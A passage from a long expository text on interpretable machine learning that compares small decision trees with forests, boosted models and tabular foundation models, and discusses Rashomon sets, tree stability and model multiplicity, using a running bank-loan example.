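Even the best possible small tree may make more mistakes than a forest. The gap varies widely between datasets and depends partly on how researchers measure it.

### The first comparisons

In Bertsimas and Dunn's 2017 test on 53 datasets, random forests classified 85.8% of new cases correctly on average. Optimal trees of depth four with ordinary splits averaged 80.4%, or about 54 more mistakes per 1,000 cases. Trees of the same depth with oblique splits, which use weighted sums of variables, averaged 82.9%, closing nearly half the gap. On the 31 datasets with few possible outcomes and few variables, the oblique trees and the forests were within 0.1 percentage points of each other, at about 85%.

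Unlike Bertsimas and Dunn's solver, MurTree usually finishes its search at that depth. Demirović and colleagues compared its trees with forests of up to 100 trees on 84 datasets. On roughly half, an optimal tree of depth four or less was about as accurate as the forest, and on the rest the forest was more accurate.

In that test, Demirović and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its accuracy on the test data, which inflates the results for both the tree and the forest. The forest probably gained slightly more, because they tried 48 combinations of settings for it and 20 for the tree. But the test also put the forest at a disadvantage, because every method received the data as yes-or-no features. A forest can normally choose among hundreds of thresholds for a variable such as income, and on 22 of the datasets it could use only those that a preprocessing step had kept.

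### What an oblique split does

Suppose borrowers default exactly when their debts exceed their savings, and both amounts are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. An ordinary split compares debts or savings with a fixed amount, so it can't compare them with each other. A tree can divide savings into four equal bands and set a separate debt limit for each. This tree has eight leaves and misclassifies about 6% of borrowers. With eight bands and 16 leaves, the error is about 3%. A single oblique split, which tests whether debts minus savings is above zero, classifies every borrower correctly.

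A forest also does well on such data. Each of its trees approximates the slanted boundary with a staircase, but the steps fall in different places, so their average is nearly a straight line. The bank could get the same result by adding "debts minus savings" as a variable, after which an ordinary tree would need only one split. Some of the published gap between trees and forests may therefore exist because the data lacked such variables.

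That oblique split is easy to read because both amounts are in dollars and have equal weight. Most are harder, like the earlier one that refuses anyone for whom

0.7 × (debt payments as % of income) + 12 × (missed payments)

exceeds 35. Our applicant, with debts at 45% of her income and one missed payment, scores 31.5 + 12 = 43.5, so the bank refuses her. It would approve her without the missed payment, or if she cut her debts to about 33% of her income. A loan officer who wanted to check the rule would have to decide whether one missed payment is really as bad as 17 extra percentage points of debt.

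If the split also subtracts 0.2 for each month in the current job, her three years lower her score to 36.3. She would still fail, but would pass after seven more months in the job. If the sum included all 20 variables, she could make up for the missed payment through any of the other 19, and the bank could no longer name one fact as the reason for refusing her. The next split on her path might use the same variables with different weights.

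### A single tree that matches a forest

*Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?* (Mao and Cao, 2024) reports that an oblique tree beat random forests by an average of 2.03 percentage points in $R^2$ on 16 datasets with numeric outcomes. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains.

Their method adjusts all the weights and thresholds in a tree at once. This is difficult with ordinary yes-or-no splits, because a tiny change to a weight usually sends every case the same way as before and gives the algorithm no hint about how to improve. During training, Mao and Cao therefore replace each answer with a number between 0 and 1:

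$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(b-a^\top x)}},$$

where $a^\top x$ is the weighted sum for a case and $b$ is the threshold. A case that falls 0.1 below the threshold counts as about 52% "left" when $\alpha$ is 1, and as more than 99.99% "left" when $\alpha$ is 100. High values imitate a real split closely but make the optimization unstable. The method starts with a low value and raises it in steps, each time continuing from the previous solution. It then tries to improve each subtree separately. The finished tree uses ordinary yes-or-no splits, but it has no certificate of optimality.

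The table gives average scores on new cases. For the depth-two and depth-four trees, it shows the largest possible number of leaves.

| Model | Leaves | $R^2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CART, depth four | 16 | 58.6 |
| Oblique tree, depth two | 4 | 70.2 |
| Oblique tree, depth four | 16 | 77.9 |
| CART, depth tuned | – | 74.2 |
| Oblique tree, depth tuned | 478 | 81.8 |
| Oblique tree with a linear formula in each leaf, depth tuned | 1,085 | 84.0 |
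| Random forest, about 309 trees | 820,000 | 81.9 |

The 2.03-point gain came from the tree with 1,085 leaves, each of which holds a linear formula. The tree contains about 20,600 numbers on average. That is far fewer than a forest has, which helps on a device with little memory, but still too many for a person to check. The tree beat the forest on eight of the 16 datasets, and the average difference was not statistically significant even at the paper's lenient threshold of 0.1.

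The tree with a fixed prediction in each leaf trailed the forest by only 0.17 points on average. But its average rank among the three tuned models (the two oblique trees and the forest) was 2.69, so barring ties it came last on at least 11 of the 16 datasets. A few large wins presumably offset its many losses. The forests might have done better with more tuning, since Mao and Cao left the number of variables per split at its default.

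The depth-four results are more relevant to a bank that wants a small model. An oblique tree with 16 leaves came within four points of the forest, while CART was 23 points behind. Most of the gain over CART came from choosing the splits together, since the best of three greedy methods for building oblique trees scored only 61.2% at the same depth. Choosing them together took 37 minutes of training on average, compared with a fraction of a second for CART, and the resulting tree has up to 15 weighted sums to read.

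### How trees compare with other readable models

A small tree may not be the best readable alternative to a forest. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods with each other on 216 datasets. Nine predict amounts and seven predict yes-or-no outcomes, with methods that do both counted twice. The comparison includes no ensembles, so it cannot show how much accuracy any of these methods gives up to one.

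On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the additive model EBM narrowly did best, and naive Bayes, which treats the variables as independent within each outcome, did worst. The results of the methods in between overlapped too much to rank them. Greedy trees with a depth of at most six were slightly ahead of the optimal sparse trees from GOSDT, which were much smaller but took about 100 times as long to train.

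This is consistent with the finding that optimal trees beat greedy ones under the same size limit, because these two methods had different limits. GOSDT's penalty could go no lower than 0.01 per leaf, so for the bank's 1,000 loans, each extra leaf had to prevent at least ten mistakes, whereas a greedy tree could keep a leaf that prevented two. The comparison also used the F1 score, which depends heavily on the rarer outcome, and GOSDT's results were especially sensitive to imbalance between the outcomes.

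Trees did worse on the 137 datasets where the outcome was an amount. A group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, ranked next after EBM. Greedy trees were in the bottom group along with plain linear models. The trees' ranking fell further when the test cases came from a range of outcomes missing from the training data. A leaf predicts an average of past outcomes, so no tree of this kind can predict an amount larger than any it was trained on. A forest averages such trees, so it has the same limitation.

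### The gap on seven datasets

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared single trees with XGBoost on seven public datasets, using *macro F1*. This is the average of the F1 scores for each outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset | Cases | Outcomes | Single tree | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Tree's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers who leave | 10,000 | Two | 0.735 | 0.601 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
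| Income (Adult) | 48,842 | Two | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 4,601 | Two | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.042 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | More | 0.932 | 0.358 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| German credit | 1,000 | Two | 0.645 | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.071 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | More | 0.844 | 0.476 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Gestures | 9,873 | More | 0.448 | 0.224 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

The single tree's shortfall in accuracy was almost 13 times as large on the gesture dataset as on the bank customer dataset, so an average over all seven datasets would be little use in planning a particular model. The shortfall also depends on the ensemble. The tree was more accurate than a random forest on the forest cover and car ratings datasets.

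These trees were not necessarily small. Elhadri and colleagues chose the depth limit from 5, 10, 15 and 20, and even a tree of depth five can have 32 leaves. A four-leaf tree would probably fall much further behind on the gesture and forest cover data. On the credit data, with only about 650 training cases, a smaller tree might have done better, because even a tree of depth five can easily overfit so few cases.

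The credit data also show that a tree's shortfall does not always come from requiring a readable model. Logistic regression came within 0.015 of XGBoost there, although it used all the variables, so it was not sparse.

Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, is a neural network that they describe as fully interpretable. They train it to produce a set of internal signals, find a short rule that describes the cases where each signal is strong, and predict with a weighted sum of the signals. It scored 0.634 on gestures, almost level with XGBoost, and 0.878 on forest cover. The rules average only two or three conditions, but a single forest-cover prediction uses about 115 signals. The rules are also incomplete, and one for the income data covers only 24% of the cases in which its signal is strong. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are a post-hoc description. XNNTab therefore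 closes most of the gap between small trees and ensembles, but it lacks much of what makes a small tree useful.

### When to expect a small or large gap

The number of possible outcomes matters because a tree with four leaves can predict at most four different outcomes. If there are seven, it will misclassify every case that has one of the other three or more. In the table above, the average shortfall was 0.039 on the four datasets with two outcomes and 0.110 on the other three. Bertsimas and Dunn's 31 datasets fit the same pattern, although they also had few variables.

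A small tree also does well when a few variables carry most of the information. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, all the methods for predicting amounts performed about equally well when one variable was closely related to the outcome. Combining many weak signals is much harder for a small tree. Suppose a borrower defaults if at least five of nine warning signs are present, and each sign is present half the time, independently of the others. A tree of depth three can check at most three of the nine signs for any borrower.

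| Signs present among the three checked | Share of borrowers | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All or none | 25% | 89% |
| One or two | 75% | 66% |

The tree is right about 71% of the time, and no other tree of that depth can do better because all nine signs are equally informative. A large ensemble could come close to 100%, but so could a scoring system that gives one point per sign, and a loan officer could work out the score without a computer. If a bank finds a large gap between its best small tree and a forest, it should try a scoring system or an additive model before concluding that it needs the forest.

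Noise in the data narrows the accuracy gap between a small tree and an ensemble, because no model can predict noise. A large dataset can widen the gap, because an ensemble can fit detail that a small tree must leave out. The forest-cover dataset, with more than half a million cases, is probably an example.

These patterns are only rough guides. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* trained a random forest to predict how much better one readable method would do than another, using features of a dataset such as its size and the overlap between outcomes. The forest predicted this fairly well when the outcome was an amount, but rarely beat a constant guess when the outcome was yes or no. The paper concludes that analysts have to train several models and compare them, which is probably also true when choosing between small trees and ensembles.

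### Boosted trees are no longer the best

Early studies used a random forest as the benchmark, and later ones usually used XGBoost or a similar boosted-tree program. In 2026 the most accurate models on many standard tables are *tabular foundation models*, which are pretrained neural networks. TabPFN, one of the best known, is trained largely on artificial tables. The bank gives it the past loans together with the new applicants, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training.

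The main evidence comes from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that its organizers selected from 1,053, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). It ranks methods with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one method is rated $d$ points above another, it should win on a share

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the comparisons between them. In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gave these results:

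| Method | Elo rating | Average gain from switching to the best method for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned | 1404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1394 | 16.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1352 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1203 | 20.1% |

The three tuned entries each combine several boosted models with different settings. TabPFN-3.5's lead of 462 points over LightGBM implies that it should win about 93% of the time, but a narrow win counts as much as a large one. The last column gives a better idea of the size of the differences. If LightGBM were wrong about 10% of cases, a 16.4% cut in its error would leave 8.4%, or 16 fewer mistakes per 1,000. A small tree that made 40 more mistakes per 1,000 than boosted trees would then make 56 more than the best available model.

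In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, ranked borrowers by default risk better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets. It also predicted the size of losses better on six of seven.

Boosted trees still outperform tabular foundation models on some datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared XGBoost with TabPFN-3 on medical data. XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. TabPFN-3 scored higher on smaller diabetes and heart disease datasets, by less than 0.02 on each.

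Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3.5 on cases from a later period than the training data, or from a group, such as a hospital, that was absent from the training data. Tuned conventional neural networks still did best on those tests and on very large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the other methods when Prior Labs excluded datasets with more than 100,000 rows. The tests on later periods matter to a bank because it trains its models on past borrowers and uses them to make predictions about future ones.

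TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and each prediction depends on the whole table of past loans. It is even harder to interpret than a forest, so a bank that used it would rely entirely on post-hoc explanations. The choice between a small tree and the most accurate model is starker now than in 2001, when Breiman graded trees and forests.

### How the measure changes the gap

The loan tree finds 140 of the 200 defaults and raises 80 false alarms. Suppose an ensemble finds 160 and raises 90.

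| | Loan tree | Ensemble | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 87.0% | 1.0 |
| F1 score for defaults | 66.7% | 71.1% | 4.4 |
| Macro F1 | 78.9% | 81.4% | 2.5 |

The gap between the same two models ranges from one point to more than four, depending on the measure. All three measures are valid, but accuracy would mislead a bank that loses much more on a default than on a lost customer. XNNTab's score on forest cover varies even more, from 0.878 by macro F1 to 0.968 by accuracy, so the shortfalls in the seven-dataset table aren't directly comparable with Bertsimas and Dunn's percentages.

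AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, puts small trees at a particular disadvantage. The loan tree gives everyone in a leaf the same risk, so it can produce only four different scores. Of all the pairs that match one of the 200 borrowers who defaulted with one of the 800 who repaid, about 15% share a leaf, so the tree doesn't rank them. AUC counts each of those pairs as half right, which gives the tree 0.86. An ensemble that ranked 60% of the tied pairs correctly and matched the tree on the rest would score about 0.015 higher, though the bank's decisions might all stay the same. The gain is useful if the bank sets a different interest rate for each borrower, but not if it only approves or refuses loans.

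The measured accuracy gap also depends on how well each model is tuned. Tuning XGBoost and combining several versions raised its TabArena rating by 149 points, enough to beat the default version about 70% of the time. A researcher who carefully tunes a small tree but runs XGBoost with its default settings will therefore underestimate the gap. Comparing a well-tuned ensemble with a greedy tree that has no suitable size limit exaggerates it.

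The choice of datasets can change the result as much as the choice of method. Bertsimas and Dunn's oblique trees were almost three points behind forests on 53 datasets but level with them on 31 of those. Demirović and colleagues counted some variants of the same dataset separately, which gives that dataset extra weight. These studies mainly used tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Their results do not apply to raw images, sound or text, where a small tree would have to split on single pixels, moments of sound or words.

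A bank can measure the gap on its own loans, but it needs enough of them. Suppose a forest is truly two points more accurate than the tree, and that for 10% of borrowers one model is right and the other wrong. With $n$ test cases, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.02^2}{n}}.$$

If the bank holds out 200 of its 1,000 loans for testing, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the tree could easily score higher than the forest by luck. With 5,000 test loans, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, and the bank could be fairly confident that the forest was better.

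## Many models of nearly equal accuracy

The bank's four-leaf tree makes 140 mistakes on the 1,000 past loans. If the bank drops the question about the current job, the tree has three leaves and makes 152 mistakes. A manager who treats trees within 1.5 percentage points of the best accuracy as tied would accept either one. Yet their predictions differ for 100 of the 1,000 borrowers, those with moderate debts and a new job, whom the bank would refuse using the larger tree and approve using the smaller one.

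Both trees belong to the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model of a given kind that performs almost as well as the best one. For a class of models $\mathcal F$, a training error $\hat L$ and a tolerance $\theta$, it is

$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\Bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal F}\hat L(g)+\theta\Bigr\}.$$

If the best tree of depth two makes 140 mistakes, the Rashomon set at $\theta = 0.015$ contains every tree of that depth that makes at most 155. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Supporters of small models like large Rashomon sets because they are likely to contain a simple model. But a large set also means that the bank could have published an equally defensible tree that refused different people.

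### Why a large set should contain a simple model

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the argument for simplicity into theorems. They compare a large class of complex models with a smaller class of simple ones inside it, for example linear models with any weights and scores with a few whole-number points. Their first theorem assumes that at least one simple model is within $\gamma$ of the best complex model on new cases. The best simple model on the training data, $\hat f_1$, then satisfies

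$$\hat L(\hat f_1)\le L(f_2^*)+\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $L(f_2^*)$ is the lowest error that any complex model could achieve on new cases. For 1,000 loans and 95% probability, the last term is about 3.9 percentage points. A matching lower limit keeps the training error from being misleadingly low, and it is tighter when there are fewer simple models to search.

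The theorem assumes what the bank wants to find out. To show when the assumption might hold, Semenova and colleagues suppose that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 has only about a 0.5% chance of including no good ones.

They acknowledge that nobody picks simple models at random. Real Rashomon sets also make up far less than 1% of the whole class. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) note that even large sets of trees, with a tolerance of five percentage points, make up only about $10^{-37}$ percent of all the trees considered. A random sample would need more than $10^{39}$ trees to have a good chance of including one from such a set.

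Another theorem doesn't require random sampling. It assumes instead that the loss changes smoothly as the model changes, and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. A large and varied Rashomon set must then contain many simple models. This conclusion depends mainly on the second assumption, which can fail. In the earlier example with nine warning signs, a great many ensembles could predict default almost perfectly, but no tree of depth three was right more than about 71% of the time.

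### How noise makes models hard to tell apart

Noise, in this argument, is the part of the outcome that cannot be predicted from the recorded facts. A borrower may default after an unexpected illness, or a clerk may record a repaid loan as a default. Suppose a large model makes the wrong prediction for 10% of borrowers, a small one for 12%, and their predictions differ for 10%. Chance then reverses a fraction $\rho$ of the outcomes, regardless of the borrower. Each reversal turns a correct prediction into a mistake or a mistake into a correct prediction, so the gap between the models' error rates is multiplied by $1-2\rho$.

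| Outcomes reversed | Large model's error | Small model's error | Gap in points | Test loans needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 26% | 27.2% | 1.2 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 42% | 42.4% | 0.4 | 25,000 |

The last column shows how many test loans the bank needs for the gap to be twice its standard error. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, the small model is outside the Rashomon set in the row without noise and inside it in the other two.

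How much accuracy the bank loses by choosing the small model depends on the source of the noise. If clerks recorded 20% of outcomes wrongly, the small model's error rate on the true outcomes is still two percentage points higher. If the same amount of noise comes from unpredictable events in people's lives, the real difference is only 1.2 points.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces four steps from noisy data to simpler models. Randomly reversed labels increase the variance of a model's loss. This makes performance on training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. Analysts notice the problem in cross-validation and switch to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class are good, so the analysts may find an even simpler one among them.

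They prove the first step for several kinds of noise and derive an error bound for the second. For the third, when they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. They prove the fourth step for trees, provided that every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong and that some variables are too uninformative to build a good tree from. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the model class became more complex. In a separate test, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average.

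Semenova and colleagues concede that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mainly experimental. The third step also matters more than the theory suggests, because a sensible analyst switches to simpler models only after they have done well on validation data. Those results come from the bank's own loans and would be just as convincing without the theory. Switching from depth seven to depth four also doesn't show that a tree with four leaves can match a forest.

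*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that noise forces analysts to simplify their models to avoid overfitting, even when a complex process generated the data. How much simplification is needed depends on the amount of data. A national lender with millions of loans could detect the 0.4-point gap in the table and might have good reason to use the large model.

The shortfalls measured in the previous section ranged from almost nothing to 19 points, so a good small tree exists for some datasets and not for others. Comparing standard methods is a quick first check, because according to the 2019 paper the Rashomon set is often large when several of them perform about equally well without overfitting. If a forest, boosted trees and logistic regression all score within a point of each other on the bank's loans, a search for an accurate small tree is probably worth the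 time. The bank can find out whether such a tree exists only by running the search and testing the result on new borrowers.

### A guarantee for the best tree

In March 2026 statisticians at the National University of Singapore proved how well an optimal tree of a given size predicts new cases. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, consider the tree with at most $L$ leaves that fits $n$ training cases best, chosen from all such trees on $d$ variables. When the outcome is an amount, they show that

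$$\sqrt{\text{excess error}}\ \le\ \sqrt{E_L}+C\sqrt{\frac{L\log(nd)+u}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-u}$. The excess error is the squared error on new cases beyond what noise makes unavoidable. $E_L$ is the smallest excess error that any tree with $L$ leaves could have, even one chosen with perfect knowledge of the population. $C$ depends on the noise and the range of the outcome. In plain terms, the best tree on the training data does almost as well on new cases as the best tree of that size that anyone could have chosen, and the difference shrinks as the data grow.

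The factor $\log(nd)$ comes from having to search for the right questions. If the bank already knew them and had only to estimate the average in each leaf, the factor would disappear. With 1,000 loans, it is 9.9 for 20 variables and only 14.5 for 2,000. An exact search compares an enormous number of trees, at most $(nd)^L$, but the risk of being misled grows with the logarithm of that number, which helps answer the old worry about searching too hard.

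The theorem needs few assumptions. The cases must be independent and extreme noise must be rare, but the variables can follow any distribution and the tree can have any shape. The bank can't use the theorem to calculate a guaranteed error, because the proof does not give a value for $C$. The guarantee is also of little use if $E_L$ is large, because then even the best possible four-leaf tree predicts badly. For yes-or-no outcomes, Xu and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the error falls faster if few cases have a risk close to 50%.

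They also find that trees are best suited to patterns that divide into regions where only a few variables matter, possibly different ones in each region, as in the loan tree. On these patterns, no method's error can fall at a faster rate than a tree's as data accumulate, apart from logarithmic factors. If $s$ variables matter in a region and the outcome changes steadily with each, the error falls in proportion to $n^{-2/(s+2)}$. Halving it takes four times as much data when two variables matter and 64 times as much when ten do.

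These rates apply to trees that grow with the data, not to a tree fixed at four leaves. Trees also gain nothing from a pattern smoother than this, because each leaf predicts a constant. A regression or an additive model fits a straight line or a gentle curve better.

### Why a few records can change the whole tree

The theorem limits the tree's error but does not determine which questions the tree uses. In the loan data, the debt question lowers the Gini index from 0.32 to 0.2857. Suppose a rival question, whether card balances exceed half the credit limit, lowers it to 0.2868, so CART picks the debt question. The bank then discovers that two borrowers who defaulted had debts of 39% of income, not 41%. With the corrected data, the index for the debt question rises to 0.2874, and CART picks the card-balance question instead.

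The next searches start from different groups of borrowers, so every later question may change too. Our applicant, who uses little of her card limit, might now get the loan. Two corrections in 1,000 records have produced a new tree that is probably about as accurate as the old one.

An exact search can have the same problem. If one tree makes 140 mistakes and another makes 141, changing two outcomes in the data can reverse which one is more accurate. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) report that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable. They attribute the instability to the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which make up the Rashomon set.

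In a forest, the two corrections would alter only some of the 500 trees, so the applicant's 310 votes for default might become 300. According to Bertsimas and Digalakis, this stability was the main reason for developing random forests. But with a forest, the bank gives up a readable model. In 1996 Breiman wondered whether anyone could make a single tree more stable without averaging, and Bertsimas and Digalakis take up that question.

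### Choosing a stable tree

To compare two trees, Bertsimas and Digalakis describe each as a set of paths. Each path has a prediction and a range of allowed values for every variable. For numerical variables, the distance between paths $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=\sum_j\frac{|u_j^p-u_j^q|+|l_j^p-l_j^q|}{2(u_j-l_j)}+\lambda\cdot\mathbb 1[\text{the predictions differ}],$$

where $l_j^p$ and $u_j^p$ are the lowest and highest values of variable $j$ that path $p$ allows, and $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the limits of the variable itself. Variables with categories add a similar term.

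In this example, one path predicts default for borrowers with a missed payment and debts over 40% of income, and debts and card balances can both range from 0 to 100%.

| Change to the path | Distance |
|---|---|
| Debt threshold moves to 45% | 0.025 |
| Card balances over 50% replace debts over 40% | 0.45 |
| Prediction changes to "repay" (with λ = 4) | 4 |

The method pairs the paths of the two trees so that the paired paths are as close as possible. Two trees that apply the same conditions in a different order therefore count as identical. With this measure, an analyst can identify the most stable trees in a collection produced by any program.

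In six medical case studies, stability improved by 38% on average and predictive power fell by 4.6%. If that fall is proportional, an accuracy of 80% would drop to about 76%, a larger loss than the gain an optimal tree usually has over a greedy one. A hospital that retrains its model every year might accept the loss, because doctors would otherwise have to learn a new tree each time. But the distance does not depend on how many people a change affects, so moving a threshold from 40% to 45% counts as a tiny change even if a quarter of all borrowers fall between the two.

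### Listing every good tree

A bank can also look at all the good trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that lists every sparse tree within a chosen tolerance of the best one. The paper also tested the alternative of resampling the data many times and building a tree from each sample, which mostly produced duplicates and trees that were not good enough to belong to the set.

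The exact programs extend the search for a single optimal tree. Suppose the bank counts each leaf as ten mistakes, so that the loan tree scores 140 + 40 = 180, and suppose no tree scores lower. A tolerance of 3% allows a total score of up to about 185. After the debt question, the best subtree scores 92 for borrowers with high debts and 88 for the rest. The high-debt subtree can therefore score up to 185 − 88 = 97, and the other up to 185 − 92 = 93. Replacing the job question with a single leaf gives the second subtree a score of 90, so the three-leaf tree qualifies. The programs keep every subtree within its limit, instead of only the best one on each side, and then combine the pairs whose total score is within the tolerance.

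Finding the exact minimum for so many groups of cases takes a lot of time and memory. PRAXIS, which Heile and colleagues released in June 2026, estimates it instead. For each possible question, it completes the tree below with a fast approximate method and discards the question if the result exceeds the budget. When it later finds a better subtree on one side than it had estimated, it adds the difference to the other side's budget and searches there again.

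The table shows how long each program took to list the trees of depth five or less that are within 3% of the best. SORTeD is a more recent exact program. "Unfinished" means the program exceeded 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
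| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | Unfinished | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Customer churn | 5,000 | 472 | Unfinished | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | Unfinished | Unfinished | 40 minutes |

PRAXIS can miss good trees because its estimates may be too high. On the 22 datasets where the full set was available for comparison, it found at least 98% of the trees on average. The sets can be huge. On customer churn and electricity data, PRAXIS found more than a million trees better than the best tree from RESPLIT, an earlier approximate method.

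PRAXIS also finds a single good tree quickly, though it doesn't prove that the tree is optimal. With a 3% tolerance, its best tree was as good as STreeD's optimal tree on every dataset that both programs finished. On a news dataset, PRAXIS took less than three minutes, while STreeD took more than 20 hours.

### How often good models disagree about a person

Many good trees can use different rules and still lead to the same decisions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how much models with similar performance disagree in a real case. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help staff judge whether inmates will return to prison for a new crime. Singh and Castillo used data on about 17,500 releases and mixed-integer optimization to build new scoring systems with whole-number points.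 They collected 78 that performed within 1% of the best they had found.

The scores were tested on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two scores picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. All 78 scores gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people. For the other 30% or so, around 560 people, the prediction depended on which score the prison used. Most of these people were close to the cutoff between low and high risk.

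The 78 scores disagreed much less than their accuracy alone would allow. If 78 scores were each wrong about 30% of people and their mistakes were spread as evenly as possible across people, pairs would agree only 57% of the time. The points for each fact varied widely among the 78 scores, but the scores tended to make mistakes about the same people.

The full Rashomon set may contain more disagreement than the 78 scores, which are only a sample because the solver ran out of time in every run. Singh and Castillo kept only scores that also treated demographic groups about equally well, and they allowed no warning sign to lower the score. Scoring systems may also behave differently from trees, where one changed question can move a whole group of people at once.

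The study also supports using simple models, since reoffending is hard to predict and many of them were about equally good. The best scores averaged 70.0% balanced accuracy on the test group, compared with 70.7% for boosted trees.

To deal with the disagreement, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the benefit of the doubt by using the lowest risk that any of the 78 scores assigns. Staff can still trace the result to one readable score. Compared with the ordinary scores, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders rated as high risk from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders rated as low risk from 17% to 31%.

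Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 71%, but part of that gain probably came from a difference between the training and test data. Reoffenders made up about 55% of the training cases but only 29% of the test cases, so the original scores were probably too high. A bank that approved every applicant whom at least one good tree would approve would make the same trade-off, with fewer unfair refusals but more defaults.

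### Stable sets and leaked data

The Rashomon set is more stable than the choice of any single model from it, as Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, first released in November 2025. Changing $K$ of $n$ records changes any model's error rate by at most $K/n$, and changes the lowest error rate by at most the same amount. A model within $\epsilon$ of the best before the change is therefore within $\epsilon + 2K/n$ afterwards. When the bank corrects its two debt records, every tree within 1.5 points of the best stays within 1.9 points, even though CART now picks a different tree.

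When Hsu and colleagues changed 6% of the records in their experiments, more than 80% of the models remained in the set. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they also widened the tolerance by $2K/n$, which is 12 percentage points when 6% of the records change. The usual tolerance is one to three points.

They also studied attempts to trick a model. A single small tree is easy to manipulate, since one changed answer can reverse a prediction. An applicant with debts at 41% of income could delay a purchase until after the bank decides. If the bank notices, it can switch to another good tree that doesn't depend on the same question. In the experiments, the trees whose predictions differed most from the optimal tree's were usually the most robust to attacks designed for the optimal tree. But if the bank switched often, applicants could no longer rely on a published tree to plan, which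 is one of the main reasons to publish it.

Publishing many good trees also risks exposing the training data. A single small tree reveals little about the people in that data, but each additional tree reveals more. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 cases, released up to 200 of them, and used an existing attack to reconstruct the cases. The reconstruction was more accurate when the released trees were more varied. A bank that wants to show a regulator its alternative trees might therefore share them privately or publish only a few.

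### Choosing among the good trees

Defenders of small models see the variety as an opportunity. Heile and colleagues point out that once a program has listed the good trees, the bank can sort them by any further criterion, such as fairness or the use of particular variables. This helps when managers can't state all their requirements in advance but can recognize a bad question when they see one. Rudin told Scallan that the full set also shows which variables matter in every good model and which matter only in some, as a list of near-best regressions does.

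In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo used a second criterion to search among models within 1% of the best. They found scores whose error rates differed by no more than about five percentage points between any two demographic groups in the test data.

If the bank picks the fairest of a million trees using the same 1,000 loans, some of the tree's apparent fairness will be luck, just as the best of many validation scores is partly luck, so the choice needs its own check. A bank could also search the set for a tree that refuses people it would rather not serve, and defend that tree as one of the most accurate. Regulators would need to know which alternatives the bank considered and why it rejected them.

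The bank would face the same problem with ensembles. Averaging makes one forest more stable, but the bank still has to choose between that forest and a boosted model of similar accuracy, and the two may disagree about applicants near the cutoff. With small trees, people can at least see how the options differ. If the bank prefers the three-leaf tree because it does not want to penalize people for changing jobs, it can give that reason to anyone who asks. An applicant with a new job could fairly question a decision to use the four-leaf tree only because it made 12 fewer mistakes.

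## Whether people understand small trees better

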